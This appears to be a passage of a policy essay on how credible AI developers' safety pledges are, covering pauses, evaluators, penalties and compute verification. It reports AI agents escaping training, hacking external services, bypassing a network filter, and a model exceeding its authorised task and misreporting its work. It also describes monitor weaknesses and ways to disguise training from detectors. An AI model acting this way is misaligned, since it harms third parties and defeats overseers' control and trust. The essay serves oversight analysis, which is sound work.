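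An insincere company would probably have paused too. Suppose another break-in would cost ten times as much as a two-week delay. A company that cares only about profit will pause if it thinks continuing carries more than a 10% chance of another break-in, and a company whose agents have just escaped could reasonably think so. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) gives two further motives. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and had already lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate but said more researchers would have left without a pause.

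OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest run for longer is slightly better evidence, since it had already resumed other training. But it restarted the run once it judged that its own new requirements were in place. OpenAI made a similar judgement about Astra, the model it was preparing to release. On 7 August it said that it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of cyber capability, and it slowed the release. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached that level and declared its safeguards sufficient. Meanwhile, the company was rewriting the framework that defines the level. OpenAI may well have been right about the safeguards, but it was judging whether it had kept its own promise.

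Anthropic's halt is open to the same doubt. In mid-August it still said that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Its models had reached outside systems because they were accidentally given internet access, and any company would stop a test in which its models were attacking other people's systems. The halt does show that pledges were a poor guide to conduct, since in February Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, but it paused some training that summer anyway.

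### A second escape

On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline got past a network filter and used a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

These times allow a small test of targets OpenAI had published a month earlier. It aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes. After the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI met its target for the alert. Unless it classed this alert as less serious, it missed its target for the pause by a wide margin. Outsiders could see this only because OpenAI had published precise numbers and later reported what happened, which supports the case for asking developers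 for figures instead of principles.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It now keeps its most advanced models off the live internet during training and gives them stored copies of web pages. This is better evidence of caution than an 11-day stop because the inconvenience continues after press coverage ends, but the company also has an obvious interest in preventing a third escape. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an earlier review by the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

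### The shelved release

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence of restraint in this group. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. In tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

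OpenAI scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra at a bad time commercially. The news came a day before its annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a new model. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

Even an insincere company would have had reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI also planned to base later models on this one, so it lost time but not the whole investment. And customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own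 work, even if they think little about catastrophic risk. The decision would have been a better test of OpenAI's sincerity if the model had been dangerous to the public but pleasant to use.

### What OpenAI reported late

Accidents also test voluntary promises, because the company has to choose to disclose bad news. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, part of the country's public health system. The disclosure came late, after the Hugging Face incident had set off wider investigations.

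In August OpenAI acknowledged that its models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. By late October, its review of past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. The later figure covers more than one incident, so it doesn't mean the August account was false. But anyone who judged the scale of the problem from that account would have badly underestimated it.

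The delay may not have been deliberate. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover all training and testing in which models used tools, so the company may not have known what its agents were doing. Dye identified this weakness in unravelling, since silence isn't suspicious if outsiders can't tell whether a company has anything to report. OpenAI reviewed its records and now has more than 100 incidents or notifications to explain, while a competitor that never checked would have a cleaner public record.

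Voluntary reporting did eventually produce the information. A company determined to hide everything would not have written to so many organisations, but it might have written to some of them, because a victim that finds an intruder in its own records can go to the press or to court. A company that expects this is better off reporting first. Incidents that leave no trace outside the developer are a harder test of voluntary reporting, and outsiders can't count them.

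### Penalties that a company cannot waive

Law can turn a pledge into tied hands by attaching a penalty to breaking it. California's SB 53 does this quite directly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows the state to fine them if they don't follow it. The main penalties are:

| Law | Duties it enforces | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
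| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | similar duties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | duties on developers of general-purpose models, including giving the European Commission information and access | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the chance of being caught and fined is 50%, a $1 million fine deters only violations worth less than $500,000. Delaying a leading AI model by a few days could easily cost more than that. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, which at the same odds would deter violations worth up to $300 million. These figures exclude the reputational damage from a public case, which may be the more serious threat in California and New York.

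Fines also can't strengthen a weak promise, because under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework that leaves out its more ambitious safety goals. Heavier penalties for breaking promises could lead companies to promise less, unless the law also sets a minimum standard.

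The legal duty to report incidents also has gaps. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it might not cover an agent that entered a foreign health portal without hurting anyone. The public would then again depend on the company to disclose the incident voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* calls for a stricter SB 53 that would require monitoring for serious incidents while models are still in training and testing. This would constrain OpenAI, but it would also constrain its competitors, and OpenAI has already paid for this kind of monitoring. A cynical company in the same position might make the same request. OpenAI's motive hardly matters to a regulator, since the rule would bind developers whether or not they are sincere.

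### The White House Accord

The federal government chose promises without penalties. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes it, each company promises four layers of control:

- technical controls and monitoring during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
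- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. A company that breaks it faces embarrassment and perhaps President Trump's displeasure, but no fine. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or prescribe a method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise.

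The accord does improve on the 2023 commitments in one respect. Wang and colleagues recommended promises specific enough for the public to check, and the signatories have since accepted dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by the same date. Anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But hiring one costs little compared with delaying a model, so meeting the first deadline will be weak evidence of what a company would do if the auditor told it to stop.

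### What so few cases can show

Suppose an outsider starts with even odds that a company is sincere, and thinks a sincere company would pause 90% of the time after an incident like the one in July. If an insincere company would pause 60% of the time, seeing a pause raises the probability of sincerity only to 60%. If an insincere company would pause only 20% of the time, the probability rises to 82%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends less on what the company gave up by pausing than on how strongly self-interest also favoured pausing, and in 2026 it did so quite strongly.

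Several pauses aren't much more informative than one if they have the same cause. With the first set of figures, three independent pauses would raise the probability that a company is sincere to 77%. But OpenAI's pauses and its shelved release all came within about three months, while the company faced the same investigations, lawsuit and staff worries. Even a perfect record would leave some doubt, since a company that keeps only half of the promises that are hard to keep has a one in eight chance of keeping three in a row.

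*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) faces a similar problem in comparing six systems for governing AI. Voluntary commitments have the weakest design of the six, but they also cover some of the most capable models, so Rost can't tell whether the design or the models' capability explains their failings. He concludes that six cases can suggest patterns but can't establish causes. The record of developers' promises is just as limited, and most of the detail concerns two American companies that publish more than most.

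The record is more useful for judging kinds of promise than for judging companies. Developers have mostly kept promises that took little effort or helped them sell, though eight failed to publish even a framework. The one explicit pledge to pause was dropped before anyone could test it. When companies did pause, it was after something had gone wrong in public, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. It would be more convincing if a company held back a profitable model while its rivals advanced and no outsider had noticed a problem. An outsider could recognise such a case only by seeing the company's test results and knowing what it had planned to release.

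## Can outside evaluators make a developer's claims credible?

A company's statement that its model is safe is cheap talk as long as nobody can check it. Once an outside evaluator can examine the model, the company risks a finding that its statement is false. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims, or add evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots. But a favourable assessment tells outsiders something only if the evaluator would have reported a problem had there been one. Five conditions matter:

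- **Access:** the evaluator can see the systems and records that would show the claim to be false.
- **Competence:** it would recognise a problem if it saw one.
- **Independence:** it has nothing to lose by reporting the problem.
- **Freedom to publish:** outsiders learn what it found and what the company kept from it.
- **Consequences:** the company suffers if its claim turns out to be false.

An evaluator that lacks access or competence can't detect problems, and one that depends on the company, or that the company can silence, can't be relied on to report them. In either case, outsiders will hear that the model is safe whether or not it is.

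### How much a "safe" report is worth

Suppose outsiders start with even odds that a model is safe. A sound evaluator notices a dangerous model 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm, while a blind or captured one always reports that the model is safe. If k is the chance that the evaluator is blind or captured, a dangerous model gets a "safe" report with probability k + 0.1(1−k). After such a report, the probability that the model really is safe is

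1 / (1 + k + 0.1(1−k)) = 1 / (1.1 + 0.9k).

The same figures show how large a penalty would deter lying. Suppose an opportunist gains 3 if outsiders trust it, as in the earlier examples, and gets only the penalty if the evaluator exposes it.

| Chance that the evaluator is blind or captured | Belief in a "safe" report | Penalty needed to deter a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 84% | 0.7 |
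| 25% | 75% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 65% | 3.7 |
| 75% | 56% | 10.3 |
| 100% | 50% | no penalty is enough |

When k is 25%, making the sound evaluators perfect would raise belief in the report only from 75% to 80%. Reducing k to 10% would raise belief to 84%, even if sound evaluators still missed one dangerous model in ten.

A second evaluator can help a lot. With k at 25%, two favourable reports raise belief to 90% if the evaluators' weaknesses are unrelated. If any records the company withheld from one were also withheld from the other, so that either both evaluators are blind or neither is, belief rises only to about 80%.

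### What outsiders found in 2026

METR's frontier risk report of May 2026 came out of the exercise in which four developers gave METR access to their internal models. An evaluator with access to four competitors can hold them all to the same standard, which no company can do alone.

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a more urgent investigation. OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a researcher from another AI safety nonprofit. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had joined the attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the investigators were first invited for two days on site, then invited back for a total of six days.

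The investigators had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output often lacked key details, was wrong or overconfident, or was very hard to understand. Mother Jones is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the investigators made these admissions themselves.

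Six days may be enough to explain a known attack, but it is much too short to establish that nothing else has gone wrong. OpenAI's own later review led it to notify more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

The review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research ran from 21 July to 11 August. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that some of the weaknesses they found could have let agents escape monitoring or security restrictions. Two outsiders with good access could evidently find important flaws within three weeks.

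The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### From the pledges to the contracts

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would bring in independent embedded evaluators with access like an employee's. Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. These evaluators could also shorten the detection lag that pacing depends on.

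On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, which are research organisations that evaluate AI models, and with Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting models' internal workings.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it | selected models at several stages of training, training data, monitoring systems and some staff |
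| Goodfire | monitor training runs and find the causes of unwanted behaviour | "deep access" to internal models and systems |
| METR | look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | versions of the model from that run, with its training, test and monitoring records |
| Transluce | judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | a handful of models, including their raw reasoning, plus selected tests and past transcripts |

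Apollo is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitoring again.

This is more access than outside evaluators usually get, but less than Altman pledged. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR had proposed in October that evaluators ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than that proposal.

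Evaluators' contact with employees is disputed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A company with something to hide would want to choose which employees evaluators met, so a list of approved staff makes a favourable report less credible, even if OpenAI drew it up in good faith.

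OpenAI replies that it is opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, that no one has yet set standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. But he sees an apparent retreat, because OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

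OpenAI also had reasons to act that had little to do with sincerity. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

The agreements could be an honest first step or, as critics argue, a way of quietly abandoning the pledge. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. If that assessment comes with the same restrictions, the critics' reading will look much stronger.

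Anthropic, Google, Meta and the other signatories of the Accord had agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. That is a weaker commitment than embedding evaluators, because an auditor could work with far less access than an employee has.

### Access is not yet evidence

Evaluators can spend months inside a company and still be unable to say whether its models are safe, especially if nobody decided beforehand what they were trying to establish. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states this problem, which would remain even if OpenAI gave evaluators everything they asked for.

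Apollo's assessment begins with four claims that it could find to be false. They concern subversion, which here means that a model undermines the measures that keep it, or its successors, aligned and under control. Mowshowitz quotes the claims from OpenAI's announcement, and in plain terms they are:

1. OpenAI's training gave models no reason to become subversive.
2. Even demanding tests and deliberate provocation fail to bring out such behaviour.
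3. No model has tried it while OpenAI's own staff were using it.
4. If a model were reasoning towards it, observers could tell.

The value of a favourable finding on the second and third claims depends largely on the fourth. Suppose Apollo finds no attempts at subversion in the records of internal use. If models can hide their reasoning, Apollo may simply have missed the attempts. The first claim is a partial safeguard, because evaluators can study what training rewarded without having to observe a model attempting subversion.

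Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of a model will not be enough to assess the risk of scheming. It wants outsiders to examine earlier versions, training data and reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. If a developer sees a worrying behaviour and trains the model until the behaviour disappears from its tests, the training may have fixed the problem or only hidden it, and an outsider who saw only the final version could not tell which.

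Naming the claim also helps readers judge a test. OpenAI argues that the most useful reports specify which claim a test setup addresses, because a model's performance depends on the tools and software around it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, go further and want regulators to make developers justify the assumptions behind their tests. For instance, a developer may assume that it has thought of every important threat, that its test tasks resemble the real danger, and that it has drawn out the model's full abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions and should have to halt development if they can't.

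A test can be wrongly reassuring even when the testers act in good faith. In 2025, government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and at first thought attackers couldn't use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), further analysis showed that attackers could, with a success rate of about 50%. Had the testers stopped earlier, they would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

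An analysis from Redwood Research describes two ways to check whether a test would catch a misaligned model. Researchers can check whether the model is capable of fooling the test, or they can plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test detects it. If evaluators found 18 of 20 planted problems, outsiders would have some basis for the 90% detection rate assumed above. But real problems may be harder to find than planted ones, and the analysis concludes that neither kind of check strongly supports current alignment tests. When evaluators test the alignment of the most advanced models, k may therefore be high even if they are honest and have good access.

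### Who controls the evaluator

An evaluator that depends on a developer for income has a reason to please it. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI developers. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power, equipment and workspace. Apollo Research says its policy is to exclude anyone with a financial interest in the organisation from an evaluation.

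Goodfire's position is less clear, since the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders should probably treat it more as help for OpenAI than as a check on the company.

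An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer in other ways. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and it must agree before an evaluator can do a second, deeper assessment. Even an unpaid evaluator could therefore soften its first report. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This gives it some protection, but the committee is part of the wider OpenAI organisation.

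Personal ties worry some people more than money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. METR has also hired a researcher from Anthropic, and some critics object to its links with the effective altruism movement, whose members have long warned about AI risk. AI companies and safety officials answer that the field is small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. Excluding everyone with connections would make capture less likely but could leave evaluators who don't know where to look for problems.

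Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival would have little reason to cover up a problem, so a favourable review from it would be unusually credible. But it would have a strong reason to exaggerate problems, and developers would be reluctant to show it anything valuable.

Control over publication matters as much as control over staff. Under the November agreements, OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, but both evaluators can explain how the removals affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring review, because readers can be suspicious of what a company withholds only if they know it withheld something, as with Grossman's apple seller.

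Two restrictions remain important. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which the public has no other way of examining. The board committee will still get the full findings.

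The agreements also differ between assessors, which makes the coming reports harder to compare. Transluce will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes general principles for reporting results, partly because developers, governments and independent researchers have such different interests.

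Three safety employees fired by OpenAI later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Dismissed employees may have a grievance, but Korbak knew the earlier arrangements at first hand, and Transluce's description of its access matches his on the main point. The dismissals, whatever OpenAI's reasons for them, could make remaining staff more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

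Government evaluators do not depend on the developer but may be open to political pressure. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is an independent division of the US Commerce Department. But according to unnamed sources in an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), White House oversight of the centre has become closer, and officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

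Informal reporting gives outsiders a reason to raise k, though it doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding. This reason is strongest when a finding would embarrass an administration that wants the industry to police itself. Foreign governments would have even more reason for doubt, because they may suspect that the centre will protect American companies.

### When it pays to investigate

Evaluators also need a reason to do the work properly, since a careful investigation costs more than a guess. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model this problem with four groups: users, developers, regulators and commentators, meaning journalists and other opinion leaders. A commentator can pay a cost c to investigate, which always leads to a correct recommendation. Otherwise the commentator makes an uninformed recommendation, which is wrong with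 probability p. A correct recommendation improves the commentator's reputation by b, and a wrong one damages it by d. Users either follow the recommendation or avoid AI altogether. If a share y of users follow it, investigating pays when

c < y × p × (b + d).

The right-hand side is what a commentator expects to lose by guessing. In the paper's numerical examples, p is 1/2 and d is 1. If b is also 1, an investigation that costs 0.5 is worthwhile only if more than half of users follow the advice. If b is 5, the same investigation is worthwhile once a sixth of them do. An investigation that costs 5 is never worthwhile at either value of b.

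Suppose first that commentators investigate developers. With the paper's figures, a developer facing a user who follows the advice can expect these payoffs:

| Conduct of commentators and regulators | Safe developer | Unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| commentators investigate | 3.5 | 0 |
| commentators guess, regulators enforce the rules | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| commentators guess, regulators do nothing | 1.5 | 2 |

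When commentators investigate, nobody adopts an unsafe product, so developers choose safety even without a regulator. If commentators guess instead, developers benefit from choosing safety only if regulators enforce the rules. But a regulator's average payoff from enforcement in this case is only 0.25, before subtracting the cost of enforcing, so regulators will often not enforce them.

Commentators could investigate the regulators instead. Users then adopt AI only when they hear that regulation is effective, so a regulator that benefits from adoption has a reason to regulate effectively. Good conduct by all four groups is stable if the cost of investigating is low enough by the same formula, effective regulation costs less than the regulator gains from adoption, and the penalty for unsafe development exceeds the cost of safety. In the simulations, accurate reporting collapses and unsafe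 development increases when reputation matters little to commentators.

Cheap investigation is not always enough, though. If unsafe AI harms its users, there is a second stable outcome in which nobody investigates, regulates, builds safely or trusts AI. Commentators gain nothing by investigating if users ignore them, and users have no reason to listen to commentators who are only guessing. As in an assurance game, all the groups could do better, but none can reach the better outcome by changing its behaviour alone.

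The model assumes that anyone who investigates learns the truth and reports it, so it leaves out evaluators who miss problems or have been captured, both of which cause a lot of trouble in practice. It also relies on users to punish unsafe developers, but a company that uses an AI model only internally has no outside users of it to lose. Balabanova and colleagues chose the payoffs for illustration. They also had language models play the four roles, which is weak evidence of how real journalists and regulators would behave.

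The model also assumes that a wrong recommendation always damages the commentator's reputation, but an evaluator that wrongly calls a developer's internal AI model safe may never be found out. Suppose only a quarter of wrong reports are discovered and the rest earn as much credit as correct ones. The highest cost at which an investigation is worthwhile then falls to a quarter of its former level. With b at 1 and every user following the advice, it falls from 1 to 0.25, so the investigation that costs 0.5 is no longer worthwhile. Laws that force developers to report incidents could therefore make evaluators more careful too, since an incident can show that an earlier "safe" report was wrong.

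## Can compliance be checked without exposing secrets?

Inspectors usually learn more than whether a state is complying, and Coe and Vaynman think this is why arms control so often fails. But three researchers worked out how an inspector could confirm that a nuclear warhead is genuine without learning anything about its design. Engineers are now trying to develop similar checks for AI.

### The warhead test

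Inspectors who oversee the dismantling of nuclear weapons need to know whether each object they are shown is a real warhead or a dummy. They could pass neutrons through it and record how many come out at each point, but the image would reveal the design. Earlier proposals therefore relied on an information barrier, equipment that takes the sensitive measurement and keeps it from the inspector. Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems more complicated and harder to authenticate. The host has to trust that the equipment won't leak the measurement, and the inspector has to trust that nobody has rigged it.

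The method they published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) avoids taking the sensitive measurement at all. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an object matches a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The host secretly loads two sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the reference warhead. It loads a low count where many neutrons will come through and a high count where few will.
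2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object under test.
3. Equal numbers of neutrons strike both objects, and each detector adds the new counts to those already loaded.
4. If the objects match, every detector ends on the same total and the inspector sees two flat grey images.

Suppose every detector should end with a count of 5,000, and 1,800 neutrons pass through the reference warhead at one point. The host preloads the detector there with a count of 3,200. If the test object has less material at that point and lets 2,600 neutrons through, the total is 5,800 and the inspector sees a mark. A flat image reveals nothing about the design, because the inspector already knew that a genuine warhead would produce one.

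A dishonest host could load one set of detectors to suit a fake warhead. But half the time the inspector would put that set behind the reference warhead, where the mismatch would show. After five rounds the host has a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection, and Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence at that stage as 95%.

*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* describes a successful laboratory test of the idea, with cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. One practical difficulty is keeping the neutron source steady. Another, explained in Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, is making sure that nobody can tell the host's preloaded counts from the fresh ones, because an inspector who could would be able to work out the warhead's design.

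### What a cap on training runs requires

An AI inspector has no reference object to compare with, and needs to know what a building full of chips has been doing for months. Suppose two governments agree that no training run may use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If a chip like Nvidia's H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run at that limit would take about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days.

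Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper subtitled *Six Layers of Verification*, divide the problem into parts. Applied to the cap, inspectors would have to establish four things:

- The government's declared training runs happened as it described them.
- Each of those runs was below the cap.
- Its declared chips did no other large training run.
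- It has no large hidden stock of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever of these the inspectors check least well, so strong checks on three of them are of little use if the check on the fourth is weak.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research. But they thought governments could probably verify many agreements soon, because physical access can often replace immature technology. For example, inspectors could count the chips in a data centre instead of relying on technology that verifies the chips' location remotely.

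| Check | What it could prove | What it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring and counting chips | how many chips a state has declared, and where they are | locations of data centres | yes, at sites that admit inspectors |
| Inspecting data centres | whether the chips are training a model | the site's layout, and possibly more through sensors | visits do; sensors have worked on single chips |
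| Recording data traffic | that nobody has secretly sent results out by cable | very little, if the records are sealed | no, it is a design |
| Re-running samples | that declared runs happened as described | code, data and models, inside a sealed facility | only as research systems |
| Chips that report on their own use | what each chip ran | very little, if the chip is secure | not against a determined state |
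| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | potentially any violation | whatever people reveal or spies find | yes, but with unknown reliability |

### Finding the chips

Inspectors would first count the chips that each government declares and install cameras so that no one can remove any unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

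The main secret at risk is where the chips are. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear bases. However, a government that fears sabotage may not want to list its data centres. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a software prototype for tracking warheads under a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational information. A register of chips could perhaps work the same way.

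A government could also leave some chips off its declaration. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that finding hidden chips is the first check to fail as violations require less computing power. They cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, and located the buildings housing just 15% of the chips. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but a site with 2,900 chips would use only about 3 megawatts.

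Even a very thorough search might miss enough chips to break a low cap. Plan A estimates that 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips would stay hidden, or about 300,000. If each were as powerful as an H100, together they could do 10²⁵ operations in about a day. Reaching a cap of 10²⁷ would take them about three months, which would give whistleblowers and spies some time to notice.

### Watching data centres

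Counting chips doesn't show what they are doing, but inspectors can check whether the connections between them are fast enough to train a large model. Training one requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires them to exchange much less. Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train large models over slower connections.

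Inspectors could also measure the electric current that each chip draws. They can't rely on the chip's own readings, because the owner controls the software that reports them and could replay a recording of permitted work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of an Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their detector distinguished between training, ordinary use of AI models and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were new to it.

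They then disguised training in four ways and tested the detector on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth hid small updates to a model among ordinary use. The detector caught only 48% to 88% of those recordings, but an extra rule raised that to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a cheat would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time.

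*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a detector that is trained only on permitted work and flags anything else, so it doesn't need examples of every way of disguising forbidden work. In a test on one H200 GPU, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them by looking for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips.

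The bigger weakness is the recording of permitted work that the detector learns from. Kimpson found that adding about 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training. Inspectors who tested the alarm with undisguised training wouldn't notice the problem, because the alarm would still go off. They would have to supervise the original recording closely, which again requires physical access.

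Both experiments used a single chip, and neither tested the detector against an opponent who kept adapting to it. Sensors can also be used for spying. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure and weights of AI models from physical signals. But their detector worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings per second, so inspectors could use much cruder sensors, which should make such theft harder.

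### Sealed records and repeated runs

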